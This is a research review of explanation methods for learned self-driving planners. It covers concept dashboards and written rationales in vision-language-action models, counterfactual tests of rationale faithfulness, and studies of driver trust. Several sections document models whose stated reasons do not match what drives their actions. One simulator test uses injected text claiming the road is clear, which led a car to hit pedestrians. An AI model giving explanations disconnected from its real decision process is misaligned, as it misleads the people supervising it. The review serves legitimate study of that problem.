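2. A generator G proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. A second encoder E combines the scene with each candidate, giving zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
4. A reward layer R gives each candidate a reward rᵢ = R(zᵢ), which is higher the more the trajectory resembles human driving.

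The car follows the candidate with the highest reward. CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network, replaces only the reward layer. In its place are a concept classifier C and a new reward layer R′, so that

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

and the car follows the trajectory τᵢ with the highest r′ᵢ. The classifier's outputs stand for types of scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A dashboard shows their values for the chosen trajectory as percentages.

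Kenny and colleagues left H, G and E unchanged and trained the two new parts together. The classifier learned from labeled scenes, while the new reward layer learned to give higher rewards to the trajectories the original planner would have chosen. In simulations on nuPlan, every measure of driving stayed within 1 percent of the original planner's. A company could therefore add CW-Net to an existing planner without retraining the whole network, with little apparent loss in driving performance.

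### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues tested a car with CW-Net on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on, the value fell and the car set off.

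That result supports the dashboard's explanation, though moving the car also changed its view of everything else. Moving the parked cars would have been a cleaner counterfactual test. The run also used a variant of CW-Net whose concepts ran alongside the planner without determining its choice, so it is not evidence that the concepts cause the driving.

Elsewhere, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver thought the cone was the cause, but the value of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, and its speed and the concept's value followed nearly the same curves as before. On a measure where identical curves score 0, the two pairs of curves scored 1.12 and 1.6, while randomly chosen events averaged more than 200.

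Removing the cone is a proper counterfactual test, and it shows that the driver was wrong. Something else at that location presumably raised the concept's value, but removing only the cone could not show what the network had mistaken for a stopped vehicle.

In the third test, the car approached a cyclist and stopped safely every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent throughout. A driver watching only the road would have concluded that the planner handled cyclists well. The driver in the test became more careful over time and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

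The caution was justified because the planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. The perception system had detected the rider, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The car's built-in rules overrode the planner and stopped the car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes this as an emergency braking procedure that activated when the car got too close.

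The dashboard also had a map of the objects that perception had detected. The cyclist was in the data behind the map and the car stopped, but the planner had not taken the cyclist into account. The low concept value warned the driver but did not identify the cause, since a poor classifier could have produced the same reading with a planner that worked perfectly. Researchers determined which was at fault by analysing the planner's inputs. This was possible because a separate perception module passes this planner a list of named objects, as in Boss. A network that runs straight from pixels to a trajectory has no such list to check.

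### How people's beliefs changed

To test the explanations on more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three events online for 120 participants. They compared a group that saw CW-Net's explanations with a group that saw generic ones. All participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief.

| | With CW-Net's explanation | With a generic explanation |
|---|---|---|
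| Average agreement with the wrong belief | 3.37 | 5.46 |
| Standard deviation | 1.63 | 0.89 |

The difference is large, at about 1.6 standard deviations. But the researchers chose three events in which the explanation gave evidence against the driver's belief, and participants only had to give up that belief. Unlike participants in the OCTET study, who had to predict the classifier's decisions, they did not have to predict what the car would do next. The study also included no case in which the driver was right and the concept display was misleading, so it cannot show whether people would have resisted a wrong explanation.

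The *Nature* version adds studies of how well people predict the car's behaviour. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 people that compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Participants given concept explanations predicted the car's behaviour better, including in surprising events. Better prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a change in stated belief. However, the public-road recordings came from a car driven manually, so the results may not carry over to someone supervising the planner as it drives. According to The Rundown, the project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

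### Whether the concepts are the real causes

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the work, calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the final stage acts only on the concepts. This is true of C's numerical outputs in the main design, where the reward layer R′ receives only those outputs, so any change in the chosen trajectory has to come through them. It is less certain that each output measures the concept it is named after.

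In the preprint, the classifier had an average precision of 23 percent and a recall of 77 percent. If a concept with those figures were labelled in 100 scenes, the classifier would detect it in 77 of them, but would also report it in about 258 scenes without that label. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31. Some of these errors may come from gaps in the labels, because a car can be close to a cyclist in a scene labelled only as approaching a stopped vehicle. According to MIT News, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million scenes with several labels each, which should reduce that problem.

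A concept can be wrong about the road and still faithfully explain the car's decision. At the traffic cone, "approaching stopped vehicle" was false, but it may have correctly described why the car stopped. However, the concepts were often wrong while the driving stayed within 1 percent of the original. If the decisions had depended only on what the concepts' names describe, so many errors should have made the driving worse than that.

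Leakage, where a concept value carries information that its name does not cover, could explain the mismatch. CW-Net's selection rule makes leakage easy because R′ has to choose between candidate trajectories in the same scene by how their concept values differ. If every concept, including "approaching stopped vehicle", had the same value for all candidates, the rewards would be equal and the planner could not choose.

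Suppose, with invented numbers, that R′ simply multiplies this one concept by 10:

| Candidate | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| Continue | 0.79 | 7.9 |

The car stops, and the dashboard shows 81 percent. If the values were 0.21 and 0.19, the car would also stop, but the dashboard would show 21 percent. The difference of 0.02 determines the decision, but the dashboard does not show it. That difference might reflect a real assessment of a vehicle ahead, or it might reflect the length of the path, the car's speed or a factor nobody has considered.

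In work outside driving, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept values can encode information beyond the concepts' definitions, and that the obvious remedies did not fully remove this leakage. The track tests of CW-Net cannot separate a concept's named meaning from any other information in its value, because they changed the car's surroundings or position rather than the concept values. To test this directly, an engineer could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to a low value for every candidate at the traffic cone and see whether the car drove on, or round all the values to whole percentages and count how many decisions changed.

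Even without leakage, CW-Net's explanations are incomplete. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that it can attribute a stop to a scene's similarity to others labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but cannot explain why the network treats them as similar. If policy B's recordings were used to train a "pedestrian ahead" concept, the classifier could learn to detect the dashboard lamp, since the lamp was lit in exactly the frames with that label. The car would then brake whenever the lamp came on, and the display would give a pedestrian as the reason.

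Some of the same researchers had earlier developed a method that compared each situation with specific training examples, and they suggest combining the two methods. At the traffic cone, such a system might have shown the engineers an actual recording that the network treated as similar. The engineers could then have looked for what the two scenes had in common and removed those features one at a time.

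## Driving models that state their reasons in words, 2018 to 2026

CW-Net's explanations are percentages for a fixed list of concepts. Other designers have trained driving models to output a sentence instead, such as "slowing for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Anyone can read such a sentence, called a rationale here, and it can mention things missing from a fixed list. But a rationale can sound right when it is wrong, because these models learn from sentences about human driving and a sensible reason for a car to slow down is usually easy to find.

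A rationale can identify a real cause without influencing the car, just as a passenger can correctly explain why the driver braked. But such a rationale stays correct only as long as the same things happen to determine both the words and the trajectory. Researchers therefore edit the images to test whether a rationale identifies real causes, and edit the words to test whether they affect the driving.

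### Reasons written by onlookers

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, collected an early set of written explanations of driving actions, called BDD-X. They asked online workers who knew US driving rules to watch dashcam videos and imagine being a driving instructor. The workers entered what the driver did and why in separate boxes, for example that the car moved left "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". BDD-X covers more than 26,000 actions in 6,984 videos, which contain 77 hours of driving.

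The driving network in this study uses attention weights, as Kim and Canny's did, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. A second network receives these outputs and writes the sentence. In one version it also reuses the driving network's attention map. In another it makes its own map but incurs a penalty for departing from the driving network's:

penalty = Σ αᵢ log(αᵢ / βᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the driving network's weight for position i and βᵢ is the sentence writer's. With two positions, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the driving network and 0.5 and 0.5 for the sentence writer give a penalty of 0.19. Identical maps give a penalty of zero. In a third version, the sentence writer has its own map and there is no penalty.

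In one clip, the driving network attended to a slow car ahead. Two versions of the explanation model were tied to the network's attention, one through a penalty and the other through a shared map, and both produced the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly. The untied version produced the explanation that the car was turning right. Over 250 clips, however, human judges accepted 165 sentences from the penalty version, 160 from the untied version and 156 from the shared-map version. The five-clip difference between the penalty and untied versions is too small to favour either.

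The judges compared the sentences with the videos, so their ratings measure plausibility. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their training sentences are "post-hoc rationalizations", because the workers could not know what the drivers were thinking. Tying the two networks' attention maps together makes a sentence more likely to mention something that could have affected the driving. Still, the driving network chooses its action before the second network writes the sentence, so the explanation is post-hoc.

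### From commentary to driving

Wayve's LINGO-1 (2023) commented on driving and answered questions about it but did not control the car. LINGO-2 (2024) both drove the car and generated commentary. Models like LINGO-2, which take in images and text and produce both text and a trajectory, are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

A VLA can produce its two outputs side by side, like the object display and the trajectory of UniAD. Many newer ones write the rationale before they plan:

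c = R(o)

τ = P(o, c)

Here o is the observation, c is the rationale and τ is the trajectory. The words can affect the driving because c appears in the second equation. But P also receives the observation directly, whereas CW-Net's final layer receives only concept values. Training may therefore produce a planner that relies on the images and makes little use of the words, and nobody can tell from the design how much it uses them.

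### Alpamayo's one-sentence reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model from NVIDIA that writes its reasons before choosing an action. NVIDIA's engineers found three common faults in existing datasets of driving explanations. Many explanations were vague, advising the driver to be cautious without specifying an action. Others cited sunny weather or wide roads, which had no bearing on the decision. Some gave causes that appeared in the video only after the decision, because the people or programs labelling it could watch the whole clip.

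To avoid these faults, NVIDIA built a new dataset in five steps, using human labellers and automatic ones:

1. Choose clips in which the driver makes a clear decision.
2. Mark the moment of the decision.
3. Record the things that influenced it, using only the video before that moment.
4. Choose the decision from a fixed list, with at most one entry for speed and one for steering.
5. Combine the decision and its causes into a sentence.

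The list has seven speed decisions, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight steering decisions, such as a lane change or a "nudge" around an obstacle. NVIDIA calls the resulting text a chain of causation. The finished model typically writes sentences like "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." The training sentences are much more specific than those in BDD-X, but they still give the labellers' account of why a human driver acted. They were written before the network learned from them, so they cannot describe how it works.

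The model's backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained on questions about the physical world. It takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a navigation instruction, and writes the sentence. A separate decoder then produces the trajectory. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several steps into an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. The decoder uses the backbone's internal values for the images and the sentence.

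Fixed equations convert the accelerations and curvatures into positions. In each step of 0.1 seconds, the speed v and heading θ change as follows:

v′ = v + 0.1·a

θ′ = θ + 0.1·κ·v + 0.005·κ·a

Here a is the acceleration and κ is the curvature, 1/r, where r is the turning radius. PilotNet produced the same quantity, 1/r. At 10 metres per second, with a = −2 m/s² and κ = 0.02 per metre, the car slows to 9.8 metres per second in 0.1 seconds and turns by 0.0198 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. Anyone can check by hand how the command becomes a path, but this calculation doesn't explain where the command came from.

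NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate the recorded trajectories and the written sentences. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers for a scene and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score has three parts: a large reasoning model's grade for the rationale, a measure of whether the trajectory matches the decision in the rationale, and an assessment of the trajectory itself, including its distance from the human driver's, collisions and jerky movement. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, this stage raised the grade for reasoning by 45 percent and the measure of consistency by 37 percent.

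The complete model planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories, and in simulation it left the road 35 percent less often. These results show that learning to write reasons improved the driving, but not that the reasons are faithful. Training the network to write about pedestrians could improve its internal representation of pedestrians even if the planner did not use the finished sentences.

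The R1 model that NVIDIA released had no reinforcement learning, whereas its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, did. Outside researchers have therefore been able to compare them.

### Editing the rationale

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests both Alpamayo models and two others, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA builds a trajectory from a fixed set of short movements, much as it builds a sentence from words. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene and then passes an internal summary to a separate planner. The researchers kept the images the same, replaced each model's rationale with an edited version, and had the model plan again.

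They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless symbols of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert the decision from another scene.
- **Mistake:** rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" becomes "nudge right".
- **Negate:** write that the action is unnecessary.

Any new wording can shift a trajectory slightly, even if the meaning is the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each rationale and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

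effect = D(τ_edited, τ_original) − D(τ_paraphrased, τ_original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If a false rationale moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is the difference, 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. All figures below are averages in metres.

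| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

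AutoVLA and ORION are affected more by whether normal text is present than by what it means. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's rationale changed almost nothing, while each of the three changes to its meaning moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more. A likely reason is that the true rationale mostly repeats what the planner already gets from the images, so the planner doesn't need it, but a false one changes the plan.

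Changing Alpamayo-1.5's rationale has at most about 19 percent of the effect of blanking its cameras, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that rationales are only weakly connected to driving. But the percentage is hard to interpret, because blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the lights, whereas a false rationale changes one decision. If that decision is which side of a truck to pass on, following the rationale perfectly might move the car by only a metre or so. Nobody has measured the percentage for a planner that fully follows its rationale.

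A false rationale contradicts the images, so a planner that uses both should follow it only in part. The edits are therefore good evidence that AutoVLA and ORION make little use of the meaning of their text. They also show that the meaning has some influence on Alpamayo-1.5, but not how much of an ordinary decision depends on it.

### Removing the object from the scene

The same researchers also ran a counterfactual test on the images. When a rationale cited a single object, such as a stopped truck, they erased the object, its shadow and its reflections from every camera view, then had the model write a new rationale and plan a new trajectory. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

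Encouragingly, the missing object did not appear in any of the new rationales, which shows that the text depends on what the cameras record and is not a stock phrase for that kind of road. But the trajectories did not always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had generated a rationale for nudging right because of a truck on the left. With the truck gone, it generated one for nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed nearly the same.

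In that case the truck affected the sentence but apparently not the path, so the original rationale was a false explanation of the path. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspecting the outputs and do not report how often they occur. Their evidence shows that the fault occurs, but a driver could not use it to decide how often to trust the text.

### Left, right and the end of the trajectory

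Their most striking numbers come from a simpler comparison. For every unedited rationale that specified going left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Matched its stated direction | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
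| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Measured by the car's endpoint, Alpamayo-1.5's rationale predicts its direction about as well as a coin toss would. However, the endpoint is a poor measure of a nudge. In NVIDIA's list of decisions, a nudge within the lane is a temporary offset, and a nudge across the line ends with the car back in its original lane. A car could move half a metre left to pass a cyclist and return to the lane centre within six seconds, and its endpoint would not show the move.

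Bends in the road make this worse. *Alpamayo-R1* gives positions relative to the direction the car is facing at the start. At 10 metres per second, the trajectory is about 64 metres long. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that stays in its lane ends up 64² / (2 × 500), or about 4 metres, to the right. If the car nudged half a metre to the left, it would still finish to the right, so the comparison would count a correct rationale as a contradiction.

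AutoVLA's endpoints are typically 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements concern turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a good measure. A fairer test for nudges would measure the car's greatest sideways distance from the lane centre as it passes the object. Until someone runs that test, the result of 71 out of 155 is weak evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 contradicts itself, though a real mismatch may explain part of it.

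AutoVLA's high score calls for caution for a different reason. The model also receives a driving instruction, so if it is told to turn left, the rationale and the trajectory can both follow that instruction without either affecting the other. The editing test also supports caution, because changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text moved its trajectory much less than deleting the text did.

### An imaginary car on an empty road

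*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's self-driving group, more directly separates the question of whether a rationale agrees with the planned motion from whether it influences that motion. The researchers ran ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared each rationale with the planned change in speed, then inserted rationales of their own. As a check, they reinserted each model's original text, which did not change the planned trajectory at all.

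ORION's words and actions agreed in 74 to 100 percent of the road segments compared, depending on the scene and distance, but the meaning of its text had no detectable effect on the planned trajectory. Inserting a rationale that had once accompanied braking shortened the planned distance by an average of 0.437 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. ORION's rationale and trajectory evidently agree because both respond to the same images.

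Alpamayo-1.5's driving often didn't match its stated rationale, partly because it tended to slow down early, so the text still called for braking when the car was already crawling. But the meaning of the text did affect its driving. On an empty road, a rationale about a car ahead made it cover 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. In single plans, text calling for acceleration slightly lengthened the predicted distance. The effects on Alpamayo-R1 were three to five times weaker.

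Nguyen and colleagues then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 stopped every time without the inserted text. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. The text therefore had more influence when the obstacle was less prominent in the images.

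When a model's text controls the car, it can explain the car's behaviour, but errors in the text can also cause errors in driving. On another empty route, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck, and failed to finish in four trials. When the researchers inserted text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The text about a speed bump therefore explained the stop fairly faithfully, even though the road had no speed bump.

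The simulator probably exaggerates these effects, because NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real camera images and the planner may rely more on text when the images look unfamiliar. ORION learned from CARLA images, so this doubt does not apply to its result.

### Questions about causes

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify causes in a scene. They labelled the visible things around a car as active, dormant or distractors. At a junction, a green light is active because it is the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk is dormant because the car would stop if they stepped out. A car parked on the shoulder is a distractor. From the labelled scenes, they wrote 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. An independent check of 365 questions found three wrong answers in the key.

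Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest of the 13 models at 70.6 percent, and the best driving model scored 69.3 percent. Guessing would score 45.8 percent, given the mix of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Four driving models scored below that, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9 percent.

A model can score below chance because it answers in the wrong format rather than because it reasons backwards. Chembu and colleagues counted any answer they could not parse as wrong, and ORION scored zero on multiple-choice questions, apparently because it did not answer in the required format. Format may also explain part of Alpamayo-1.5's result, since NVIDIA trained it to write one particular kind of sentence.

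Chembu and colleagues suspect another cause, the reward for matching text to trajectory. They think it ties the text to typical driving and discourages correct statements about unusual possibilities. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with this reward, scored 33.7 points lower than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model they use as its parent. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from its trajectories, lost only 2.3 points. The comparison is suggestive, but the models differ in many other ways and nobody has retrained one with the other's reward.

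Answering questions about a scene is also different from explaining one's own action. A model might correctly answer that cars must stop at red lights and yet brake in response to a dashboard lamp. Across the 13 models, question scores were almost uncorrelated with trajectory accuracy (r = −0.1). A good score therefore doesn't establish that a model's rationales are true, although a poor score is a reason to doubt them.

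### Why the results for Alpamayo-1.5 differ

Chembu and colleagues also inserted rationales, but their result for Alpamayo-1.5 differed from those of the other two studies. In a test where the car was accelerating through a green light, they gave the model five incompatible rationales, including one to brake for a red light and others to turn left or right. The planned trajectories stayed close together, and they concluded that the text is ornamental.

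| | Edited rationales | Simulator | Green-light test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 recorded events | Two empty routes, plus obstacles | One recorded scene |
| Inserted text | The model's own sentence with a changed decision | New sentences in the model's style | Five rationales for different actions |
| Measure | Average movement beyond that of a paraphrase | Distance covered, and crashes | Spread of the plotted trajectories |
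| Effect on Alpamayo-1.5 | Up to 19% of blanking the cameras | Large | None |

The number of scenes is the most important difference. An average effect over 349 events can include many scenes where the text changes nothing, and a single scene may be one of them. This is likely at a clear green light, because in the simulator the text had the least influence when the images were unambiguous.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the text still had no effect on Alpamayo-1.5 when Chembu and colleagues also hid the camera images and the car's recent motion. A planner that follows words when the images are weak should have followed them then. The method of inserting the text may be responsible. It did affect OpenREAD once the images were hidden, but Alpamayo has a separate trajectory decoder that reads the backbone's internal values. The null result could therefore mean either that the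 decoder ignores the text or that the inserted text never reached it. The scene also came from nuScenes, whose camera layout and frame rate differ from those of Alpamayo's training data.

The study with edited rationales deserves the most weight because it used many real scenes in the model's native format and controlled for wording. Together with the simulator results, it indicates that the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's rationale influences its driving. The influence appears modest in familiar scenes and larger where the images are unfamiliar or the obstacle is easy to miss. Nobody has yet shown how this influence varies across real roads, which an investigator would need to know before relying on the rationale from a particular crash.

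### Rewarding consistent text

One proposed fix is to train models more strictly for consistency. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the rationale had stayed the same or got worse. They argue that matching the final decision to the trajectory leaves the rest of the text unchecked.

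Their model writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a decision. A second network, called Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each of five links holds:

1. The description fits the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The trajectory carries out the decision.
5. The trajectory also fits the justification.

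Suppose the text describes a cyclist ahead, justifies slowing and states a decision to yield, but the trajectory speeds up. The first three links hold and the last two fail. Checking the fifth link is useful when a decision is too vague to test, because the trajectory must still fit the stated reason.

During training, the model's reward combines the accuracy of its trajectory with the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.1, the sum is −2.72, so a single contradiction greatly reduces the reward even when the rest of the text is good.

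Foutter and colleagues trained the model on American driving scenes and tested it on about 20,000 German ones. They used Google's Gemini model to check whether all five links held.

| Training | Average trajectory error | All five links hold |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for trajectory accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Added reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
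| Added reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio gained 18 points over a reward for accuracy alone, with slightly lower accuracy, but only about 4 points over the existing way of rewarding good reasoning. Part of the gain may come from matching how Gemini, the judge, labels rationales, because Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels. Those labels are mostly sensible, since the majority of human raters agreed with them 87 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the link. Even after this training, nearly four rationales in ten failed at least one check.

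Foutter and colleagues also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both words and trajectory in about five scenes (7.6 percent), compared with about three (4.6 percent) for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of about two scenes is too small to show that consistency training helps with rare hazards. Both models failed in more than 90 percent of the scenes.

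### Why consistency is not enough

A faithful rationale must be consistent with the image and the trajectory. If a rationale correctly says that a car slowed for a cyclist, the image must contain a cyclist and the trajectory must show the car slowing. A rationale that fails either check is false, so checks like Pinocchio's can detect false rationales. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies run-time monitoring, which can also detect them by comparing the rationale with the trajectory as the car drives.

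A rationale can pass every check and still be false. Suppose policy B brakes only when a dashboard lamp is lit, and engineers add a text generator that works from the camera image. At each recorded stop, the generator outputs "pedestrian ahead, so stop". All five links hold, since the pedestrian is there, stopping is a sensible response, and the trajectory stops, but the rationale is false because the car braked for the lamp.

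Further training on those recordings would not help, because every output already receives the maximum score. In the counterfactual test that exposes policy B, where the pedestrian is edited out but the lamp stays lit, the car would brake while the text described a clear road. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a model can write fully consistent text while computing its action without using that text.

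Their definition of complete faithfulness is stricter than necessary for an explanation. It requires that the scene affect the action only through the text, so that replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" would always produce a right turn. No short sentence could meet that standard in traffic. "Yield to the cyclist" does not give the cyclist's position or the curve of the road, so a planner needs the images as well. A rationale can still be a faithful but incomplete explanation if changing the cause it gives would have changed the action.

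### Training a planner to follow its stated decision

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) makes the connection between words and trajectory part of the training data. The model chooses one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate) and adds a target, such as a final speed. A written rule assigns every possible trajectory to one of these decisions. If the planned speed falls below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds, the trajectory counts as stopping. Otherwise, a change in speed of more than 1 metre per second counts as slowing or accelerating, and anything less counts as keeping speed.

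A table converts the decision into a code, which the planner receives along with information about the scene. In ordinary recordings each scene comes with only one decision, so the planner could reproduce the driver's trajectory from the scene and ignore the code. The same weakness let policy B ignore pedestrians. To remove it, the researchers calculated trajectories for the other decisions by keeping the driver's path and changing the speed along it. They excluded alternatives that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The planner then had to produce different trajectories for the same scene, depending only on the code.

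On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from its planned trajectory in 1.8 percent of frames, compared with 83.5 percent for MindDrive, the earlier model it builds on. In a related test, removing the calculated alternatives raised the mismatch from 2 to 25 percent. When researchers replaced Commit2Drive's chosen decision with a different one, its trajectory followed the new decision in at least 99 percent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 percent for MindDrive. This is better evidence than agreement alone because it shows that changing the decision changes the plan.

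The car's actual movement still differed from the stated decision in 52.4 percent of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to constant replanning. The model might decide to slow down and plan accordingly, then decide half a second later to keep its speed, so the car never slows.

The stated decision also tells the passenger what the car is about to do but not why. "Slow" explains the planned speed only as a driver's foot on the brake would. A trained network chooses "slow" based on images, and the consistency training does not test whether the network's stated reasons are the real ones. The decision covers only speed, so steering has no such explanation.

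The planner needs only a decision and a target, so engineers can also use a written rule to supply them. Zhang and colleagues added one rule for red lights and another for imminent collisions without retraining the planner. When the red-light rule makes the car stop, an engineer can trace the decision to the rule and to the light that the perception system reported. The driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

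## What explanations do for drivers, investigators and regulators

A short dashboard message can describe what the car is doing ("slow") or give the reason ("cyclist ahead"). A 2014 simulator study suggests that this difference affects how well people drive.

### Announcing the action or giving the reason

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested 64 university students in a simulator at Stanford. The students drove the car themselves, but it braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Before it braked, a voice told one group "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead" and a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard nothing.

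Over a 12-kilometre course, students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, the most of any group. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.06 times, the fewest. Students who heard a reason also rated the car higher on qualities such as intelligence and reliability. But students who heard both the action and the reason felt more anxious, annoyed and frustrated than those who heard the other messages.

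Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which it did not control. They think the full sentence was too much to take in during an emergency. The experiment tested neither idea. The driving result also calls for some caution, because the groups differed significantly on only one of six measures, and not on collisions. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of at least one difference this strong.

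The researchers had programmed the braking themselves, so every reason the students heard was true. Drivers of a car with a learned policy cannot be sure that the reasons they hear are true.

### When the explanation is wrong

Robert Kaufman and colleagues studied false explanations in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), a simulated driving study with 232 participants. The car drove equally well in every condition, and the researchers varied only the accuracy of its explanations. Kaufman's thesis, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), gives these average ratings:

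| Explanations | Confidence in the car's driving | Preference for relying on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.16 | 3.65 |
| Small errors | 3.68 | 2.43 |
| Large errors | 2.84 | 1.60 |

The preference was a yes-or-no answer that Kaufman rescaled to run from 1 to 10, so 3.65 means that about 29 percent of answers favoured relying on the car, and 1.60 means about 7 percent.

Participants evidently judged the driving partly by the commentary. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the planner and the explanation both use the same list of objects, a car that reports a cyclist as a parked van will probably also plan for a parked van. If a separate network writes the explanation, the mistake may not affect the driving, in which case the passenger loses confidence in a car that is driving properly.

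Difficult traffic scenes affected people's comfort more when the explanations contained small errors than when they were accurate. This extra effect disappeared when the errors were large, probably because people were already uncomfortable. People could even be more forgiving of a very poor explanation in difficult scenes.

Kaufman's participants could notice the errors because they could see the road. A false explanation that fits the scene, such as "pedestrian ahead" in a car running policy B, would probably not have lowered their ratings.

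### Trust and prediction

Most studies measure trust, which is easy to ask about. Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on the car when the outcome is uncertain. But a driver who supervises a car needs to be able to predict what it will do next more than they need to trust it.

Suppose a car handles 95 situations in 100 and the driver has to take over in the other five. If a display makes the driver fully confident in the car, the driver never takes over and all five end in failure. With a second display, the driver recognises four of the five but also takes over unnecessarily six times, and one failure remains. The first display would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire.

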